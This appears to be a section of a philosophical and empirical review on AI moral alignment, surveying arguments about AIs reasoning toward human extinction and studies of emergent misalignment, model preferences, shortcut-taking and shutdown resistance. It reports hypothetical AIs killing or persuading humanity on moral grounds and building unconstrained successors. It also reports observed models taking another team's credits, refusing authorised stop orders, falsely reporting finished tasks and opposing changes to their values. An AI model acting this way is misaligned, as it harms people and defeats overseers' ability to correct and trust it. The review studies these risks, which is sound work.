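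Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill take the reasoning further, pointing out that even a drive to the shops can slightly change when other people conceive a child, and therefore which people are born. The driver then partly causes everything those people suffer. Many deontologists think causing harm is worse than allowing it, so their view seems to imply that we should do as little as possible. Mogensen and MacAskill meant this as a challenge to deontologists. D'Alessandro thinks deontologists have a good reply, which is that causing harm is no worse than allowing it when the act doesn't increase anyone's risk of being harmed. This reply would justify the drive, but it doesn't obviously justify having children.

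An AI that opposed having children might refuse to help with fertility treatment, or switch itself off. But suppose it expected people to use it, or a modified version of it, to fill other galaxies with 10^23 new people. If it wanted to minimise its own wrongdoing over time, it might kill the 10^10 or so people alive now to avoid helping to create those new people. Korsgaard reads Kant as allowing someone to lie to a murderer to avoid becoming a tool of evil. The AI might appeal to this reading and decide that stopping us was a kind of self-defence.

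The step to killing everyone depends on the view in the middle row of the table. Several philosophers defend that view, but an AI that simply wouldn't kill anyone now would not take this step. Persuasion is harder to rule out. Nearly every moral theory allows an agent to argue honestly for its opinions, and a superhumanly persuasive AI might need to convince only a few leaders. D'Alessandro doubts that we could draw a clear line between brilliant persuasion and manipulation. The AI might also buy up the resources that civilisation depends on and price them so high that few people could afford to raise children.

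Contractualists think morality depends on principles that people could agree to. Many hold that it is wrong to impose serious harm on people without their consent. This rule becomes dangerous if an AI applies it to birth. Every life includes serious harms and nobody can consent to being born, so the AI could conclude that having children is wrong. On T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Almost everyone would reject a principle that required human extinction, but the AI would have to judge whether those rejections were reasonable. If it were certain that having children was wrong, it might dismiss our objections as irrational. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns also found no obvious objection to voluntary extinction in Scanlon's theory, so an AI that followed the theory could talk us into extinction without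 thinking it had done anything wrong.

John Taurek's version leads to danger in a different way, because it doesn't add up harms to different people. Taurek argued that ten deaths are no worse than one, since nobody suffers all ten. Some philosophers who agree would decide whom to save by tossing a coin weighted by the number of people on each side. An AI that used this method to choose between losing all of humanity and losing half of it would have a one-in-three chance of choosing extinction. With a fair coin, the chance would be one in two.

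Designers could reduce the asymmetry so that harms count only twice as much as benefits. The life with 50 units of pleasure and 10 of pain would then be worth creating, because its pain would count as only 20. But D'Alessandro points out that the more equally designers weigh harms and benefits, the closer they come to consequentialism. He thinks a libertarian theory based on people's ownership of themselves might avoid some of these problems, but it is unclear how it would stop someone from engineering a deadly virus in a garage.

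People who find that their favourite moral theory recommends extinction usually take this as evidence against the theory. D'Alessandro says we can't rely on an AI to do the same. This is a fair concern, but an AI that was good at moral philosophy could treat an appalling conclusion as evidence that it had made a mistake. His argument is strongest against AIs that apply one theory with complete confidence.

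### Putting safety before morality

D'Alessandro concludes that we should choose safety over moral alignment when the two conflict and the risk of catastrophe is great enough. Unlike extinction, a safety measure can usually be reversed. To trust an AI that wanted to end humanity for moral reasons, we would have to be confident that its principles were right, that training had given it those principles, that it applied them correctly, and that it made good approximations when it couldn't apply them exactly. If we gave each of these a 90 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, the chance that all four were true would be 0.9^4, or about 66 per cent.

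His other reasons would apply even if we were sure the AI was right about ethics. We may have non-moral reasons to survive, such as our long-term plans, and he doubts that morality always overrides these. Moral realism may also be false. Moral rules might then have no more authority than strong social conventions, but we would still have our reasons to protect our own future. Finally, he cites Bernard Williams, who imagined wise and benevolent aliens concluding that the universe would be better without us. Williams thought we would be right to resist them out of loyalty to humanity.

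Committed utilitarians will reject the appeal to loyalty as prejudice. The argument about reversibility should persuade more of them, because a utilitarian who isn't certain that the AI is right also has a reason to wait.

### What is right and what is permissible

An AI's designers could give it the goal of doing whatever is morally right and leave it to work out what that is, instead of choosing a moral theory for it. Bostrom discusses this "moral rightness" proposal in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace notes in *Superintelligence 24* (2015) that such an AI would have nothing to do if moral realism were false. In a passage quoted in *Taking Turing by Surprise?* (2018), Bostrom therefore suggests that the AI should either shut itself down or follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" if it thinks it sufficiently likely that there are no suitable moral truths. Arbital's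 *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains this volition as roughly what people alive now would want if they knew everything the AI knew, thought as fast as it did and understood themselves perfectly, to the extent that they would agree.

Bostrom also considers a less demanding proposal, in which the AI does what humanity's extrapolated volition favours among the morally permissible options. Suppose an AI could give nearly all resources to happy digital minds, keep most resources for humans, or enslave the digital minds for our benefit. If the first option is morally best, the second permissible and the third forbidden, an AI that does what is morally best will choose the first. An AI that follows the less demanding proposal will choose the second, if that is what we would want.

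This difference disappears if maximising utilitarianism is true, because then only the best act is permissible. If pleasure is the only good, both AIs would turn the universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and we would all die. Bostrom says he would rather keep the Milky Way for humans and other animals, which would leave a hundred billion galaxies for hedonium. He admits this means not always putting moral permissibility first, but thinks it is consistent with giving morality great weight.

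Häggström disagrees in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014). He argues that what happens in other galaxies is irrelevant because the choice affects only the Milky Way, and he compares citing them to excusing a murder because seven billion people are still alive. Bostrom might be choosing 10^24 thriving beings over 10^45 even happier ones, which on this theory would be vastly worse than any wrong anyone has committed on Earth. Häggström shares Bostrom's preference but denies that it gives morality great weight.

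Häggström is right if hedonistic utilitarianism is true. Someone who believes in a moral constraint against killing can say that destroying humanity is worse than failing to create happier beings. But if they are right, hedonistic utilitarianism is false and the Milky Way needs no special exemption. Bostrom's compromise therefore needs a justification other than the morality he imagines to be true, such as the non-moral reasons D'Alessandro mentions.

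Other proposals set limits that don't depend on what the AI discovers about morality or about our wishes. An AI that followed our extrapolated volition would deceive us if it concluded that we would approve of some well-meant deceptions. *Position* (2026) proposes a rule against deception that would hold whatever we wanted. *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026) recommends a constitution that guarantees a minimum level of welfare to beings who already exist and protects the institutions people need to keep thinking about ethics. These limits would protect us from a mistaken moral theory only if the AI had a motive to respect them.

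### Rejecting harmful options as acts

Carlsmith thinks this motive matters more than whether an AI shares our values. Even an AI with perfect long-term goals would have a reason to take over the world to achieve them, and he wants to avoid any takeover. He would rather have an AI that follows instructions and rejects "rogue" acts, such as resisting being switched off. It should obey even when obeying now means it will obey less in future, for example when it is told to let people shut it down.

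He argues that such an AI need not think like a human. One AI might care about honesty and another about "schmonesty", a strange concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs in some other cases. If honesty keeps the first AI safe, schmonesty may keep the second safe too, provided the two concepts agree in the dangerous situations it actually meets. Similarly, two honest people can disagree about bizarre hypothetical lies and both be trustworthy in practice.

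An agent that maximises a slightly wrong goal searches for the outcome that scores highest on that goal, which may be terrible by our standards. An agent that uses a slightly wrong filter only has to sort its options correctly. Carlsmith compares this to the difference between recognising a cat in an unusual photograph and producing the most cat-like image possible. A program with a slightly odd concept of a cat may still recognise cats very well.

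The comparison is less reassuring if the agent also has long-term aims, because it will then look for plans that get past the filter. Carlsmith accepts that people will want AIs with long-term aims, such as making money over ten years without breaking the law. Suppose a filter misses one harmful plan in a thousand. An agent that considers 10,000 harmful plans will find about ten that the filter allows, and can choose whichever serves its aims best. AI researchers call this the problem of the "nearest unblocked neighbor". A paperclip agent that couldn't lie, steal or use force might still buy the world's steel and farmland legally.

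The agent could also build a successor without its moral constraints. If it cares only about not lying now, it can build a machine that will lie for it without breaking its rule. For the same reason, it might not mind losing the rule later. Its designers would also have to prohibit these acts. Carlsmith hopes they could, but he doesn't want to rely on motives alone. He would also limit the agent's opportunities to gain power, and give it long-term aims only as part of particular instructions. He still thinks it would be extremely dangerous to depend on strange motives to restrain machines smarter than we are.

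### Promoting kindness kindly

Grietzer thinks that a clever agent will get around rules like "never lie", but that turning good behaviour into a goal is also dangerous. An AI might want to be as corrigible as possible over its lifetime, meaning as willing as possible to let people correct it. It might then seize power to stop people from making it less corrigible. It might even kill us and replace us with beings it would find easier to treat well. It would be making the same mistake as the agent that coerces people today so that it will coerce people less tomorrow.

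Grietzer's alternative is an agent with virtues, which follows the formula "promote x x-ingly". A kind person wants there to be more kindness in future, but tries to bring this about by kind means. In the essay's proposed decision rule, the agent chooses the act a with the highest value of

V(a) = f(x(a)) + g(F(a))

Here x(a) is how kind the act a is, and F(a) is the total kindness the agent expects of its own later acts if it does a. Both f and g have upper limits, and g's is lower.

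Suppose f, the score for an act's own kindness, ranges from 0 to 10, and g, the score for the future kindness it brings about, ranges from 0 to 3. An ordinary kind act might score 9 + 1 = 10. A slightly less kind act that would make the agent much kinder in future might score 8 + 3 = 11, so the agent would choose it. A brutal seizure of power that would guarantee a million years of kindness might score only 1 + 3 = 4, because future kindness can never add more than 3.

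An agent like this will be effective only if kind acts usually lead to more kindness. Grietzer compares two ways to become a great actor. Someone could become US president and then use the fame to get good parts, or start in a small theatre and win better parts by acting well. Acting is worth pursuing for its own sake partly because the second way works. Grietzer thinks kindness and honesty are similar, so training and competition will tend to strengthen them. This is plausible where people can recognise and reward good behaviour, but less so where an agent could gain more by exploiting people who trust it.

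Virtues also have to cover everyone the agent could affect. Grietzer imagines an AI marriage therapist on Mars that is devoted to one couple and takes the Earth apart for computing power so it can help them better. Being an excellent therapist doesn't prevent this, so the AI must also be kind, honest and respectful in everything it does. Even then, its restraint depends on how it judges its own acts. If it gave a painless takeover 9 out of 10 for kindness, the decision rule would give it no reason to hesitate.

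## What trained AI systems show about moral knowledge, goals and power

Some claims in this debate are about how learning shapes behaviour, and researchers can test those on today's AI systems. They can check whether a more capable system behaves better, whether its preferences are coherent enough to guide its behaviour, and whether it takes resources when they would help with a task. No experiment on these systems can show whether moral facts exist or what a superintelligence would want.

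Most of the evidence comes from language models, which learn to predict the next word in huge amounts of human writing before developers train them further to be useful. A model might explain why theft is wrong, choose honesty over theft in a questionnaire, and still take another team's money when a task seems to require it. The explanation is evidence that the model understands morality, the questionnaire shows which values it states, and only the task tests how it acts.

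The evidence is strongest for moral understanding. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, models that reason better also seem to reason better about morality, and recent chatbots handle difficult dilemmas well. But an amoralist, who understands morality without being moved by it, could handle them well too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with AI agents that could send email and run commands on a computer. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when it hadn't, though it could presumably have explained why false reports are wrong.

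### Whether skill brings good values with it

Railton suggests that moral learning and general learning depend on each other. He writes, in a passage that Dung quotes, that sensitivity to moral considerations might be hard to remove "without serious impairment of other aspects of general intelligence". If he is right, a developer who trained the morality out of a capable system would also make it worse at solving problems.

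Dung thinks the way developers train AI systems gives some reason to expect the opposite. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned it. Developers choose the reward, and the system can become excellent at earning almost any reward they choose, unless it is too rare to learn from. Some programs have learned to go round in circles forever in a video game because this scored more than playing it as intended.

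These programs show that a system can be very skilful at something pointless, but their skill is narrow, and Railton's hypothesis is about general intelligence. Dung accepts that we don't yet know whether training on an arbitrary reward could teach a system to handle a wide range of real-world tasks. He also uses "goal" in a thin sense, to describe a pattern in a program's behaviour. Someone who thinks having a goal requires more than that could deny that the program going round in circles has one.

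In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen argues that language models never separate knowledge from values. People's writing expresses what they approve of as well as what they know, so a model that learns to continue their sentences picks up both. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", it will almost certainly add something like "morally wrong". Heylighen thinks a model designing a paperclip factory would never propose human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training, except perhaps discussions of Bostrom's example, makes that a plausible next step.

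Heylighen also thinks no real intelligence could keep its knowledge separate from its values. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, so there are 30^60, or roughly 4 × 10^88, possible sequences. Life has far more possibilities than chess, so an agent that tried to check every plan for making paperclips would never finish. Intelligent agents cope by ignoring nearly everything, and Heylighen thinks they use their values to decide what to ignore.

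This is a good argument against an agent that calculates everything, but chess programs beat every human without examining every possible game. They roughly estimate which positions are promising, and these estimates serve only the aim of winning. A paperclip agent could have an equally good sense of what matters for making paperclips. Heylighen doubts that such shortcuts carry over easily from one field to another, but people do this, including people with terrible aims. An intelligent agent may need some values to direct its attention without needing decent ones.

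Heylighen is more convincing about language models, but his optimism about them still depends on whether a model keeps the values it absorbs from human writing through its later training.

### When narrow training has broad effects

In 2025, researchers further trained a language model on computer code that contained security flaws. The model then behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes this effect, called "emergent misalignment", as misbehaviour in unrelated contexts after training on harmful examples from one field.

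*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers presented the same faulty code as material for a course on computer security. The flaws in the code can't explain this difference, so the model apparently responded to the purpose the code seemed to serve.

The 2026 paper traces the effect to a kind of character, or "persona", that the model could already imitate before the harmful training. It identifies a pattern of internal activity common to four unrelated fields. Suppressing this pattern during the harmful training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding it to a model that had received no harmful training raised misalignment to as much as 45.4 per cent. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more fields made the misalignment worse.

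The effect is also uneven. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that models answered some questions much worse than others after harmful training, and that their internal activity before that training helped predict which ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tend to recommend harmful things. It also notes that researchers still disagree about why the effects spread so far.

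These results give Railton's hypothesis only partial support. A model's moral traits seem to be connected, since damage to one spreads to others. But his hypothesis also requires the damage to spread to the model's other abilities. If a model's morals can get worse while its abilities stay the same, Dung is right. The existing evidence doesn't settle this. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out that the usual score doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. The score can also change a lot when a different judge marks the same answers. The paper's benchmark measures ability separately, which any proper test of Railton's hypothesis must do.

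The experiments support Heylighen's claim that models absorb values along with facts, but they make it less reassuring. Human writing includes villains as well as decent people, and a model that can predict both can imitate either. Narrow training can then change which of them it resembles. The model may even need some moral understanding to go wrong in this way, since it has to recognise that the same person might produce both insecure code and bad medical advice.

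### What models prefer and what they work for

Several arguments about power assume that an advanced agent has coherent preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reported that language models increasingly do. They showed 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred. Because a model doesn't always give the same answer, the researchers treated the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with an average μ and a spread σ. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

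P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the standard function that turns a distance along a bell curve into a probability. If the average utilities of x and y are 2 and 1, and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should choose x about 92 per cent of the time.

The formula predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, and in the largest, under 1 per cent of sampled triples contained a cycle. As models got larger, they increasingly valued intermediate situations by how likely these were to lead to good results, as an agent that understood means and ends would.

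Some of the preferences were ugly. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models were more opposed to gaining power by coercion, which is reassuring, but they were also more opposed to future changes in their own values, as Bostrom would have predicted. These were only answers to a questionnaire, though, and Mazeika and colleagues don't claim that the models tried to prevent such changes.

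*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, June 2026) gives reasons to doubt how much these preferences mean. Ajayi and colleagues point out that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed set of choices, and tested whether the preferences held up in new cases. They took 100 outcomes, produced seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, and had models compare every version with 30 other outcomes. Making an outcome more attractive should never make a model less likely to choose it. On average, the 16 model set-ups met this standard across all seven versions only 59.5 per cent of the time, and the best did so 80.1 per cent of the time.

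Larger models were not always more coherent. In the GPT-5.4 family, the largest model scored 41.3 per cent and the middle-sized one 54.1 per cent. When the models reasoned before answering, these scores rose to 58.6 and 74.3 per cent.

A model fails the test if its chance of choosing an outcome dips from 50 to 48 per cent at a single step, even if the overall trend is upward, as it reliably was in about three-quarters of cases. But a model that always chose the other outcome would pass, because its chance of choosing the first would never fall. The most reasonable conclusion is that models' preferences have a general direction but lack the order that a utility function suggests. These preferences may not belong to the model alone, since *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's ranking of countries changes with the context in which people use it.

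Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model will work harder for something it prefers. They first confirmed that the choices of seven models were coherent in Mazeika's sense, with a fitted utility function predicting 94.4 per cent of new choices. They then had the models compete by writing essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations. If a model's work won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome from near the top or near the bottom of that model's own ranking. AI judges that didn't know about the prize preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

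The models could do better work. When Zhou and Ackerman urged them to make an effort, their work won 76.8 per cent of comparisons. The prize also made some difference, because work that would pay for something harmful won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work done for no stated cause. The models seem to have responded to an obvious harm but not to their own rankings.

These rankings are like the stated goal of Seth Herd's employee, who didn't care whether he finished his report. We can't infer from GPT-4o's answers about lives that it would seize power to save people in Japan. But models do work on the tasks people give them, and resources can be useful for those tasks however a model's answers rank countries.

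### Resources and survival as means

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven realistic computer tasks. Each task had an approved method and a shortcut, such as taking another team's money or interfering with a planned shutdown. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut.

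The researchers varied the circumstances to find out why models took shortcuts. When the approved method couldn't succeed, shortcuts rose from 4 in 210 runs to 37. In one such case, a cloud-computing budget was 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team, whereas GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. In another comparison, where the rules allowed the shortcut, models took it 7.6 percentage points less often when it wouldn't help. So the models took shortcuts partly because the shortcuts were useful.

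Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. The approved method was available in those runs and nearly always worked, so even a ruthless agent would have had little to gain from breaking the rules, as in the calculation about gambles. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models weren't weighing costs and benefits.

Taking 500 credits is very far from disempowering humanity, and Thorstad has argued that flawed goals alone are not enough to lead from one to the other. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence that the models were planning coherently against their users. Their results also can't show that agents with very different final goals would seek the same things, because all the models were trying to complete tasks people gave them.

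Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, found that power-seeking was rare when they put seven models in charge of a simulated computer system. Over 2,800 tasks, they used an AI judge to detect attempts to gain more access or resources than the work required, or to avoid oversight or shutdown. After correcting for the judge's mistakes, they estimated rates of between 0 and 5.6 per cent across the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate and tended to start later tasks before anyone asked it to. The researchers attributed some of this to confusion.

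In some runs, researchers warned the models that they would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70 per cent of their tests. Claude Opus 4.6 often responded by repairing earlier work, and openly gave its low score as the reason. This is a kind of self-preservation, but a conscientious employee who feared for her job might do the same.

Motives were even harder to judge when the researchers sent the models an authorised order to abandon a task. Opus 4.6 refused 60 to 70 per cent of these orders, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 per cent of runs. An agent protecting its goal would refuse, but so would one that suspected an impostor, and both models wrote that they doubted the order was genuine. Azarm and colleagues counted these refusals separately from power-seeking, though in each case a legitimate order had failed to stop the model.

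There is a similar dispute about an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested whether thirteen models would keep solving maths problems rather than allow themselves to be shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen could count as evidence against widespread resistance. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues add that unclear instructions may explain much of the resistance in such tests.

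In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave a fairly small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, the same 76 scenarios at 16 stages of its training, which included reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a computer could check, for instance in mathematics. An AI judge looked for reasoning in favour of such things as deception or avoiding shutdown. Such reasoning appeared in 25 per cent of answers at the first stage, rose to 46.1 per cent early in the reinforcement learning, and fell to 11.8 per cent by the end. One might have expected power-seeking reasoning to become more common, because reinforcement learning trains a model to get results.

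The exact figures are unreliable, because a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55 per cent of answers at the peak. A model can also write in favour of avoiding shutdown without trying to avoid it. Still, the fall counts against the view that training a system to succeed pushes it steadily towards power. It counts less against Dung, who claims only that a system can become good at earning almost any reward. Power may be of little use to a model that earns its reward by solving equations.

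More capable models have appeared since these experiments, and none of the experiments offered a model a realistic chance of lasting control over anything important. A model that would seize power only if it expected to keep it might therefore behave as well in them as a model with no interest in power. Models might also behave better because they suspect they are being tested. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found only 11 clear signs of such suspicion in their 1,680 runs, though a model could be suspicious without mentioning it.

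### Choosing a model's values

Developers have to decide how a model should behave even if philosophers never agree about moral realism. Anthropic has written a "constitution" for its Claude models. Heylighen describes it as a set of ethical rules for a model to take into account, and Azarm and colleagues identify honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness as its core values.

A company can train a model to be honest without deciding whether honesty is right regardless of what anyone thinks. A realist might say that the company is teaching the model a moral truth, while an error theorist might say that it is giving the model a useful habit. Parents also teach their children to be honest without settling this question. This approach doesn't depend on Häggström's "tall order" either, because the model doesn't have to discover morality for itself.

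The developers still have to choose good values and make sure that the model acts on them. Opus 4.6 took no shortcuts in its 168 runs of one test, but refused most orders to stop in the other. It may have been taking rules seriously in both tests, since it said it thought the orders were a trick. A model can't work out whom to believe from a written commitment to honesty and harmlessness.

Mazeika and colleagues used US census data to simulate a representative assembly of citizens, then altered a model's preferences to match the assembly's. The model became less politically biased, including on questions that hadn't been part of the process. Developers who use this method leave the choice of values to a group, but they still have to decide whose opinions should count, which is hardly less controversial than deciding what is right. And if models put no more effort into the outcomes their answers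 favor, as Zhou and Ackerman found, giving a model the assembly's preferences may change its answers more than its behavior.
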